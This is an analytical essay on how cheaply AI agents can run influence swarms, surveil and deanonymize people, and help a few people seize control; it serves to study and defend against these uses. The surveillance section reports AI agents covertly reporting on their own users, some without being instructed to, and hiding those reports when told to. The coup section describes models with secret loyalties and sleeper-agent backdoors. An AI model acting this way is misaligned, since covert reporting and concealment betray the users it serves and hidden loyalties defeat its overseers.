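Suppose a company wants a town to approve a quarry. With older software, it might have had 500 accounts post the same slogan, which a platform could easily spot. In a swarm of AI agents, one account might pose as a retired teacher and chat about gardening for months before mentioning that the town needs jobs. Another might pose as a young father who dislikes the company but reluctantly supports the plan. If the father's argument gets more replies, other accounts start posting versions of it.

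The aim is to create a false consensus. People often judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it, which is sensible if the others made up their minds separately. Suppose a resident starts out 50% sure that the quarry is safe, and thinks that any one neighbour's opinion is right 60% of the time. Each independent neighbour who calls the quarry safe multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten of them raise the odds to 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so the resident should be about 98% sure. But if the company wrote all ten opinions, and would have written them whatever the truth, the resident should still be at 50%. The swarm works if the resident can't tell whether the opinions are independent. None of the posts has to contain a false statement about the quarry, so fact-checking wouldn't help much.

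Some of what Schroeder and colleagues describe has already happened. Deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) appeared in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In experiments, people have rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently to get them into AI companies' training data. Private sellers also offer coordinated influence campaigns at low prices.

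Such swarms are still mostly hypothetical. Schroeder and colleagues write that one adversary "could" operate thousands of personas and that swarms "may" run millions of small experiments on their audiences, but they give no example of an operation with all five features. They also suggest that swarms might drive critics out of public life, or spread so much doubt about institutions that people accept a postponed election. They expect these harms to depend on how platforms rank posts and make money.

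### What happened in 2016

The best-studied influence operation predates modern language models. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 US presidential election. At least 32 million US users may have been exposed to posts from Russian-sponsored accounts.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked repeated surveys of 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds. It found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian influence accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the 2016 election campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 of these posts a day, compared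 with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

The study doesn't prove that the operation had no effect, because it covered only Twitter and a survey of this size could miss a small shift. Schroeder and colleagues add that the Russians also wanted to spread distrust, and that the cost and speed of human workers limited their operation. Agents remove much of that limit, but more posts would have made little difference if they had gone to the same 1% of users.

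### What a thousand accounts would cost

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word. If an operator runs *N* accounts that each make *m* posts a day, and each post uses *t* tokens at *c* dollars per million, the daily cost is

*N* × *m* × *t* × *c* / 1,000,000

For 1,000 accounts making 20 posts a day at 2,000 tokens each, this comes to 40 million tokens, or $40 at $1 per million.

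AI companies usually charge more for text that a model writes than for text it reads. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025, it charged $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. If each post takes 1,800 tokens of reading and 200 of writing, 20,000 posts a day would cost $36 for reading and $20 for writing, or $56 in total. Newer models have different prices, but even at ten times this cost the operator would pay only $560 a day.

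A true swarm would need more tokens, because its agents have to read replies, consult their memories and plan. At 50,000 tokens per post, nearly all of them used for reading, the same 20,000 posts would cost about $1,000 a day. At two minutes per post, the same output would take people about 670 hours a day, which is more than 80 people working full days, and would cost over $3,300 even at $5 an hour.

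This calculation excludes the cost of accounts. Platforms often require a phone number to open one, and sellers supply numbers that can receive the confirmation message. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks this market, put the average price of a US number at 26 cents in the year to July 2025. At that price, numbers for 1,000 accounts cost $260. If the platform closes each account after ten days on average, replacing them costs another $26 a day.

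The larger loss from detection is an account's history, which is harder to value in dollars. When a platform closes the retired teacher's account, the operator can buy another phone number for pennies but loses months of conversations about gardening. A swarm depends on lasting identities, so it loses more when detected than a crude network that posts copied slogans.

The formula's largest omission is the audience. It gives the same price for 20,000 posts whether a million people read them or nobody does. An operator who wants to be sure of readers has to pay for adverts, recruit influencers, or persuade an editor to publish something.

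### How well AI persuades people who are listening

AI systems can change minds in experiments. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Schroeder and colleagues cite this as evidence that language models can shift deep-seated beliefs. However, the chatbot was arguing for the truth, so it had good evidence to offer.

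In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published a much larger set of experiments, with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations with a model were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. Including many factual claims helped more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

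Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk with a model that argued for one of the candidates. The model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were around 10 points.

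These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to spend several minutes talking to a chatbot. If only one in a hundred people who came across a fake account had such a conversation with it, a shift of 3.9 points among those who did would average 0.039 points across the whole audience. The experiments also used one chatbot at a time, so they provide little evidence about false consensus, in which many apparent strangers seem to agree.

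### Operations in 2025 and 2026

Firms now do some of this work for governments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The users posed as Americans and posted comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms, and wrote reports on how to build accounts with believable daily lives. The operation resembled a swarm in some respects, but people still directed it.

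Most of the posts received little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI has a stake in this debate because it needs data centres, but that would give it more reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down. In August, X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them were posting in ways that could manipulate the debate over US AI and energy policy.

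An Iranian operation did better by submitting articles to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators invented seven authors, used ChatGPT to polish and pitch their articles, and placed almost 100 of them in small outlets around the world. The UK-based Middle East Monitor ran at least 21. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a firm for hire but couldn't identify the firm.

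OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also exposed a Russian operation that seems to have reached further than any other OpenAI had found. According to their internal reports, the operatives impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish site covered it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

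AI did little of the persuading in that case. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. They also ran a fake research centre. Much of its published work appeared to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Another Russian effort promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts. Fortune (2026) found that the institute's listed experts included people who had died before it was founded.

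Lobbyists can get attention more easily, because public agencies invite comments on proposed rules and are expected to consider them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether internet companies must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. The campaign didn't use a language model and its comments were often repetitive, but a model can make every comment different.

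In a more recent case, southern California's air quality agency rejected rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters in June 2025, after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had used CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, for the campaign, and that some people denied having written the comments sent in their names. The comments reached the people voting on the rules before the vote, though they may not have decided the outcome.

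### The 2026 midterm elections

In October, before the US midterms, officials worried that foreign governments would use AI to plan entire campaigns, though it wasn't clear that they were doing so (Drozdiak 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). Russia was the most active. Kremlin-backed groups were returning to tactics from earlier elections (Bond 2026, *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*).

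The best-documented case is a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The video drew more than 850,000 views in its first day before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next morning, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to users who asked about it. Little reliable reporting existed yet, so the chatbots had almost no sources that contradicted the accusation.

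CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reports that foreign meddling and AI adverts did not seem to sway the election results, though experts told CNA that they may have deepened divisions and eroded trust. Rumours of election fraud also spread widely, most of them domestic and not necessarily written by AI. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that these rumours died down after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. His statement apparently had more effect on the rumours than the thousands of accounts that had kept them going.

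### Is attention the real limit?

Sceptics argue that influence operations are limited more by distribution than by the cost of content. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told NPR in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more and translate better, but that they still struggle to put the material in front of people in a credible way (Michigan Public (2024)). The Chinese data centre campaign had the same problem two years later, with much better models.

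However, better writing can sometimes attract attention. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thinks the Iranian operators would have struggled a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets would publish. With ChatGPT's help, they got articles into outlets that already had readers. A chatbot also has the attention of anyone who asks it about a candidate.

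An operation can also succeed without changing anyone's mind. Linvill and his colleagues studied 11 invented stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, that Storm-1516 spread mainly through influencers. The stories contained unusual details, such as a shopping trip to Cartier, so the researchers could count posts that mentioned both Zelenskyy and the detail. On average, a story made up about 8% of all conversation about him on X in the week after it appeared (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). Linvill argues that this can matter even if beliefs stay the same, because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. The figure probably includes some posts that mocked or debunked the stories, since these would use the same words. Influencers also contributed more to it than agents did.

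The sceptics have been largely right about national elections so far, because a fake account there competes with news media, celebrities and the candidates. Their argument is weaker when the audience is small or is obliged to read. A few dozen convincing accounts could dominate a town's discussion of a quarry, and an agency has to read the public comments it receives. The exposed operations are also a biased sample, since a swarm that worked well might never be caught. That possibility is a good reason to keep looking, though not evidence that such a swarm exists.

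### Detecting, verifying and labelling

Platforms can look for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, such as hundreds that post the same links within minutes of each other. They can do this without deciding which opinions are true. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run such detectors continuously and let outsiders audit them. But a swarm of agents can vary its timing and wording, and real supporters of a cause often post the same thing at once. On a platform with 10 million genuine users, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 100,000 people. Platforms also may not try very hard, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that help them sell advertising.

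Checking that each account belongs to a real person would add much more to the cost of a swarm than tokens do. Cryptographic methods could let people prove they are real without revealing their names to other users, which would protect dissidents and whistleblowers. But millions of people have no identity documents, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Charging a small fee would be simpler. At $1 a month per account, the network that X found would cost $200,000 a month to maintain, but a swarm of 1,000 accounts would cost only about $33 a day, which many organisations could afford.

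Labels on AI-generated material are the weakest of these defences against a determined operator, who can use an open-weight model that adds no label. Labels may also lead people to trust unlabelled material. Unlabelled AI-generated material is also hard to detect. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.

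Providers' account bans and the EU's ban on manipulative AI add some protection, but operators come back. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation, apparently run by a marketing company, that returned a year after OpenAI first exposed it and also used other companies' AI tools. Governments can help by warning platforms and election officials about foreign campaigns. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that this cooperation weakened in the United States before the midterms.

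Most of these measures target fake accounts and would have done little against the Iranian articles or the Peruvian school events. Simpler checks might have worked better there. An editor could hold a video call with every new author, and a school could phone the education authority before organising an event. An agency that receives 20,000 comments could contact a random sample of the people named on them. If 10% of the comments were sent without the named person's knowledge, a sample of 50 would have an over 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one, though the agency would still need the people whose names were used to reply. Chatbot companies could have their products warn users when a claim is new and has few sources, as many search engines already do.

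## How cheaply can organisations use agents for surveillance?

Unlike an influence campaign, surveillance can work without its targets noticing it. It needs only the watcher's attention, which used to be expensive because people had to follow suspects, listen to calls and read letters. Sensors and computers made information cheap to collect, and agents can now read it cheaply too. In tests, most leading models reported on their users when the deployer's instructions called for it, and AI systems identified many anonymous people for a few dollars each. There is much less evidence about how often organisations use agents for surveillance.

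### What it cost to follow a suspect

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days with a GPS device. All nine US Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." Following someone for a month took a large team, so police rarely did it.

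Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated how much these practical protections had been worth. They compared the cost of several ways of tracking a suspect, valuing an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
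| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier Sprint | $0.04 | $30 |

The GPS device is cheap because it needs only four hours of human agents' time, to install and remove it, plus a $40 service fee. A beeper still needs two agents on duty around the clock.

Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb for courts that a new surveillance technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one or less. They concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it fits the US Supreme Court's decisions. In the 1980s the Court let police track beepers on public roads, and this cost a little over a third as much as following a suspect with five cars. A beeper cost almost 300 times as much as GPS tracking.

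Their figures cover the cost of collecting the information but not of reviewing it. The omission matters little for a car's route, which an investigator can take in quickly on a map. It matters more for email, because somebody who collects a thousand people's messages still has to read them.

### What agents make cheaper

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who each send and receive 100 messages a day. At 30 seconds per message, reading them all takes about 833 hours, or more than 100 people working full days. At $20 an hour, that costs about $16,700 a day. If each message is 500 tokens long, an AI model has to read 50 million tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million input tokens at its release, so reading the messages would cost $50 a day, or five cents per employee. A more careful agent that used ten times as many tokens would cost 50 cents per employee a day.

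Employers could already search messages for keywords very cheaply, but a search finds only the words someone thought to look for. It would miss an employee's message about a job interview that said only "Tuesday went well, please keep it between us". An agent can connect that message with a gap in the calendar and a request for a reference, then write a report and send it to a manager.

People still have to decide what to look for, check whether a report is true and act on it. Checking could easily become the largest expense. If the agent wrongly flagged 1% of 1,000 employees each day, somebody would have to investigate ten false reports a day. An employer can save that money by not checking, but the agent's mistakes would then harm employees.

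### Agents that report on their users

Jeong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *AI Snitches Get Glitches*, investigated agentic surveillance, in which an assistant covertly reports on the person it works for. They count an agent as surveillant if an added surveillance instruction has two effects:

- Pr(the agent sends information from the user's session to someone outside the task) ≥ *δ*
- *d*(answer with the instruction, answer without it) ≤ *ε*

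Here *δ* is some rate above zero, *d* measures how much the two answers differ, and *ε* is small. Under this definition, the agent informs on the user while still giving them nearly the same help. The definition applies whether or not the report is justified, so it covers an agent that reports a crime as well as one that reports a job search.

To measure how readily agents would do this, the researchers built SurveilBench, a set of 330 invented scenarios in companies, education and policing. There is something to report in 303 of them and nothing in the other 27. In each scenario, the user asks an agent that can send email to summarise a folder of 11 files. Five files contain the main evidence, five are routine documents such as newsletters, and one lists contacts such as managers, regulators and journalists. The researchers tested ten models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and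 Grok and three open-weight Chinese models.

At first, the agent's instructions didn't tell it to report anything, but six of the ten models sometimes did anyway. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported in a small share of scenarios, GLM 5.1 in more than 35%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90%.

The abstract by Jeong and colleagues gives a much lower baseline of "at least 3–30%", with Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example. The words "at least" make this technically compatible with the results, but the higher figures are a better guide because the detailed data support them. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed someone outside the organisation in every run that involved an internal problem, such as unauthorised access to records. These unprompted reports fall outside the formal definition, which requires an added instruction.

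The researchers then spent less than $12 to have another AI model tune the deployer's instructions. With the tuned instructions, nine of the ten models reported in 75 to 97% of scenarios, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed below 20%. The instructions had been tuned only for Sonnet 4.6, so a deployer could apparently change models without retuning them. The whole evaluation cost about $600, or a few cents per folder.

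Users would have had trouble noticing the reports. In scenarios involving public danger, the summaries of agents that sent reports by email scored only 0.2 to 1.8 points out of 100 lower than those of agents that did not. When the researchers asked four of the models directly whether they had contacted anyone, all four answered truthfully. When instructed to conceal the reports, the models disclosed fewer than 10% of them.

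Some agents reported the monitoring itself. In scenarios about employees' private lives, Gemini 3.1 Pro told a government body about the employer's surveillance in 36% of runs. One email's subject line included the phrase "potential surveillance of protected labor activity". Some of these emails went to addresses that weren't in the contact list. The same model also reported the employee to a government body in 61% of runs, so it wasn't simply taking the employee's side. It apparently treated surveillance as wrong but didn't count its own emails about the employee as surveillance.

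### How far the simulated files can be trusted

Nearly half of each SurveilBench folder concerns the incident, whereas a real mailbox might contain one relevant message among thousands, along with images, recordings and jokes that an agent could misread. An AI model wrote the SurveilBench files, and the agents may have suspected they were being tested.

The rates also vary greatly with the material. Sonnet 4.6 emailed a government body in 80% of runs on an older benchmark, SnitchBench, but in only about 6% of SurveilBench's public-danger runs. It never did so in runs that used real emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal in 2001. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in every Enron run. Gemini's tendency to report therefore seems robust, but Sonnet's varies too much for a single percentage to describe it well.

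The evidence on false alarms is weak. With the tuned instructions, most models sent no reports about the 27 harmless scenarios, but the researchers had used those same scenarios to tune the instructions. Even if the scenarios had been new, zero errors in 27 would be compatible with a true error rate of about 10%.

In June 2026, Jeong and colleagues wrote that no evidence of agentic surveillance in real use had yet surfaced. However, they demonstrated it among themselves with a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude Cowork. In their scenario, a doctoral student asked the agent for a summary of outstanding work, and the agent found a job offer and told the student's supervisor about it.

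### When should an agent report wrongdoing?

In one SurveilBench scenario, a company's home batteries have caught fire and burned people. A manager asks an AI assistant to avoid the words "fire", "hazard" and "recall", even though, according to an internal memo, the company must notify the regulator. An agent that reported this could protect customers who have no other way to learn of the danger.

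In another scenario, an agent works out from recruiters' replies, résumé edits and reference requests that an employee is looking for a new job. Reporting this mainly gives the employer power over the employee, since a job search endangers nobody. Reporting someone's political views is worse still, because the state could punish the person for them. In one scenario, an agent flags a student visa applicant over political activity.

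In many cases, whether a report is protective depends on who receives it as well as on what happened. For example, if an employee pastes a company password into a public AI tool, the security team needs to know, but a regulator or journalist usually doesn't. With the tuned instructions, agents chose recipients more sensibly, but they also reported personal matters to employers far more often.

There is a good case for letting agents report serious dangers on their own. Unlike human whistleblowers, agents don't risk losing their jobs. A company might also be less willing to hide a hazard if its own software could expose it.

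An agent sees only some of the evidence and may not know that the company has already reported the problem to the regulator. An attacker could plant false documents to provoke an accusation, and nobody can recall an email once a journalist has read it. An agent also has to search through a lot of innocent material to find a rare hazard, and under the theory of contextual integrity, that search can be wrong even if it leads to a correct report.

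The unprompted tests give little reason to trust models with this decision. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported every public danger, but also most of the personal matters. It would be safer for an agent to refuse to help with concealment and tell the user why, but this won't be enough if the user is the one hiding the danger. An organisation could therefore agree with its staff on a short list of serious dangers that the agent may report to an independent safety officer, who would check the evidence before contacting anyone else.

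### Putting names to anonymous people

Surveillance is more useful when the watcher knows whom they are watching. A few details can identify someone in supposedly anonymous data, but finding the name usually took a specialist or hours of work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 needed only general instructions to reproduce a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings.

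Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, but the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers before the test. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. The success rate would likely be lower for truly anonymous accounts, because people trying to hide are probably harder to find than people who publish their real names.

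Agents can also identify some people from phone location records. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) simulated such records around the real homes and workplaces of 43 Swiss volunteers. The agents named 18 people correctly and one wrongly. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, or about $5.35 per correct name. The method relied partly on Swiss public registers, and the researchers didn't measure how long the same work would take a person.

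Data brokers sell location records without names attached. Journalists documented one dataset covering 12 million US phones. Trying to identify every owner, at $2.24 per phone, would cost about $27 million, which a government could easily afford. But public directories might block that many searches, and most of the attempts could fail.

Removing names from a text offers limited protection. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best agents identified about 48% of them. The researchers then masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that agents had identified. At least one agent still succeeded on 85% of the sample.

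A model may be able to identify an anonymous writer without searching the web. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts with no web access and no list of candidates. It named the writers of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, written for a 2020 machine learning conference. It also named the user behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The rate was 69% for comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, and 2% for comments by people with none. A well-known blogger may be unable to write anonymously, though someone who has written little online is still hard to recognise.

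When an organisation searches many accounts and few belong to people an agent could find, the wrong names can outnumber the correct ones. Suppose an agent correctly names the owners of 67% of the accounts it could match and wrongly names the owners of 1% of the rest. If it could match only 100 of 10,000 accounts, it will produce 67 correct names and 99 wrong ones. A careless operator might accuse all 166 people, but accepting only confident answers can prevent most of the errors. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could still find about 9% of the matches, and 90% of the names it gave would be correct.

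### What employers, police and states already do

Most documented surveillance with AI doesn't involve agents. Software that reads number plates or scores productivity, for example, analyses data in a fixed way, and people decide what to do with the result. An agent would choose the next step itself. It might look up the car's owner and then search that person's posts.

Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that thousands of employers track where workers are, how much they do and what they write. Managers tracked the length of one pharmacist's appointments, then told her to spend less time with patients. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a group that helps workers organise, says employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour. University researchers found that common monitoring programs shared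 workers' names and email addresses with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it.

*Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report by California research and labour groups that names dozens of such products. Some keep collecting data outside working hours.

Burger King has come closer to the combination of help and monitoring that Jeong and colleagues warn about. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot in employees' headsets that warns them when a soda machine is running low and tracks whether cashiers say "please" and "thank you". The company was open about this, and checking for polite words is far simpler than reading someone's mail. But because one product does both, workers can't easily give up the monitoring without losing the help.

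US police use number plate readers and facial recognition, and increasingly have access to data from people's own devices, according to Bolts' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once Surveillance* (2026). Some departments also run AI over live camera footage in what they call real-time crime centres. These systems automate much of the watching, but investigators still do most of the follow-up work.

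States have used automated analysis for years. In 2019, Human Rights Watch examined a police app in Xinjiang, in western China, that was part of a system that flagged residents for behaviour such as using too much electricity. Officials had to enter much of the data by hand and investigate the people the system flagged. Agents could do some of that work. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to review student visa holders' social media accounts for apparent support of Hamas.

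The clearest case of a state using an agent to read private information is the espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in 2025, in which Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The campaign targeted foreign organisations rather than the state's own citizens. Governments have good reason to keep such uses secret, so the lack of publicly known domestic cases is weak evidence that none exist.

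### Which defences would work?

Telling staff what their assistant may report, and to whom, is the cheapest defence. But this has the same weakness as asking for their consent, because employees who need the assistant for work can do little with the information. The warning also makes people more careful about what they write, including when they have something important to say about their employer.

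Local processing means running the model on a person's own device, so that messages don't have to go to a provider's servers. This protects people from the provider and anyone who breaks into its systems, but not from an employer that controls the device. It can also help someone spy on others, because running an open-weight model locally leaves no record with a provider that could detect the misuse, as Thees and colleagues point out.

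Model refusals could prevent some surveillance. Providers can also forbid it in their contracts, an issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US military. Jeong and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 shows high refusal rates on a set of tasks that includes surveillance. In their own tests, however, OpenAI's service blocked only 35 of the 303 scenarios for its two models, and the reason was unclear. Models also rarely refuse to identify the writer of a text. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of texts.

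An agent that withholds a person's name may already have found it. When Wen and Li told agents to protect privacy, the agents correctly named 22% of the people in the sample, down from 75%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it in a search, where anyone with access to the search records could find it. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block identification, because each step looks harmless on its own.

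An independent audit is a more direct check on a deployer that hides what its agent does. An auditor could put invented evidence of a job search in a test account, ask the agent for ordinary help and see whether it contacts anyone. If the agent reports the evidence 75% of the time, three independent tests have a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of exposing the reporting at least once. The auditor should also inspect the search records and outgoing messages, since the agent's answers may look normal. The audit works only if the auditor tests the configuration employees use and can return without warning, because the employer could change the instructions the next day.

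Legal limits can make surveillance expensive again, for example by requiring police to get a warrant. Under Bankston and Soltani's rule of thumb, constitutional protection should apply when agents read mail for a few hundredths of what people would cost. One objection is that this punishes police for becoming efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but a sudden large increase in police power needs new limits. Their rule is only a proposal, and it concerns the government, not private employers. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the Supreme Court's decisions on digital tracking make real-time crime centres' current use of AI video analysis a search, though it treats the question as still open in the courts.

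If agents make it cheaper to identify people, existing law could also cover more data. The EU's data protection rules apply to supposedly anonymous records if someone is reasonably likely to be able to identify the people in them. Thees and colleagues argue that agents strengthen the case for applying these rules to location records, which would make it harder for brokers to sell them as anonymous.

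A law could ban particular uses of workplace surveillance, such as inferring who is looking for another job or who supports a union. The ban would apply whether an agent or a manager made the inference, so new products wouldn't make it outdated. Employees would still need independent audits to find out about violations, because an agent can report on them without changing anything they see.

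## Could agents help a few people control many?

Even when propaganda and surveillance are cheap, a ruler depends on other people. Police have to make arrests and clerks have to process orders, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or resign. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within days. If agents could do this work, a ruler or employer would need far fewer people to agree.

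*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest version of this argument. It is a forecast about future AI systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A milder version of the argument applies to workplaces today.

### How much protection refusal gives

Suppose a plan needs all *n* people involved to cooperate. If each cooperates with probability *a*, independently of the others, they all cooperate with probability *aⁿ*.

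In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment on obedience, 26 of 40 participants, or 65%, gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level. If a plan needed ten people that obedient, all ten would comply only about 1% of the time (0.65¹⁰). Refusal can therefore protect a country even if most people obey orders.

The formula exaggerates the protection, because rulers pick loyal people and replace those who refuse, and a soldier is more likely to obey when everyone else does. Agents could weaken the protection much further. Copies of one model with the same instructions will mostly make the same decision, so a plan that needs a thousand copies is hardly more likely to fail than a plan that needs one. This can also work against the ruler, who would lose the whole workforce at once if the model refused. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who trains the model and who writes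 its instructions.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-enabled coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with the help of AI, and warns that this could happen even in established democracies.

A head of state could use openly loyal AI systems to control a population. A government might gradually replace soldiers and officials with agents that obey the existing chain of command. This would look proper, since soldiers are also supposed to obey. But if nobody has told the agents which orders to refuse, whoever is at the top can use them against the courts or the legislature.

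Someone who controls a model's training could also give it a secret loyalty, making it serve them while appearing to serve its owner. The model might behave normally until it received a secret phrase, or it might favour that person whenever detection was unlikely. A government could then buy the model for its army without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. If the model later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The plotter might not need many such systems, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene.

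Some experimental evidence suggests that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. However, writing bad code in response to a fixed trigger is much simpler than being loyal to a person, which would require good judgement in situations that training hadn't covered.

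Finally, a few senior people in a company or government could keep the strongest systems to themselves, leaving everyone else with weaker tools. They could use those systems for hacking, persuasion and planning until they were powerful enough to stage a coup.

### Software that already manages people

For years, employers have used software to assign, rate and discipline workers, a practice called algorithmic management. In 2019, The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed about 300 people in roughly a year for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse. Amazon's system tracked each worker's pace and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, though the company said supervisors could override it.

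Many firms use software to manage workers. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. These figures include quite simple programs, so they don't mean that software runs most workplaces. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool got something wrong.

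Evidence on the effects of electronically monitoring workers is mixed. Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag likely theft by staff. Theft fell by 22% and revenue rose by about 7%, apparently because staff put more effort into selling. But when Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples from studies of monitoring, they found no overall improvement in performance and slightly more stress. Monitoring seems to help with specific problems such as theft, but employers can't count on it to make people work harder.

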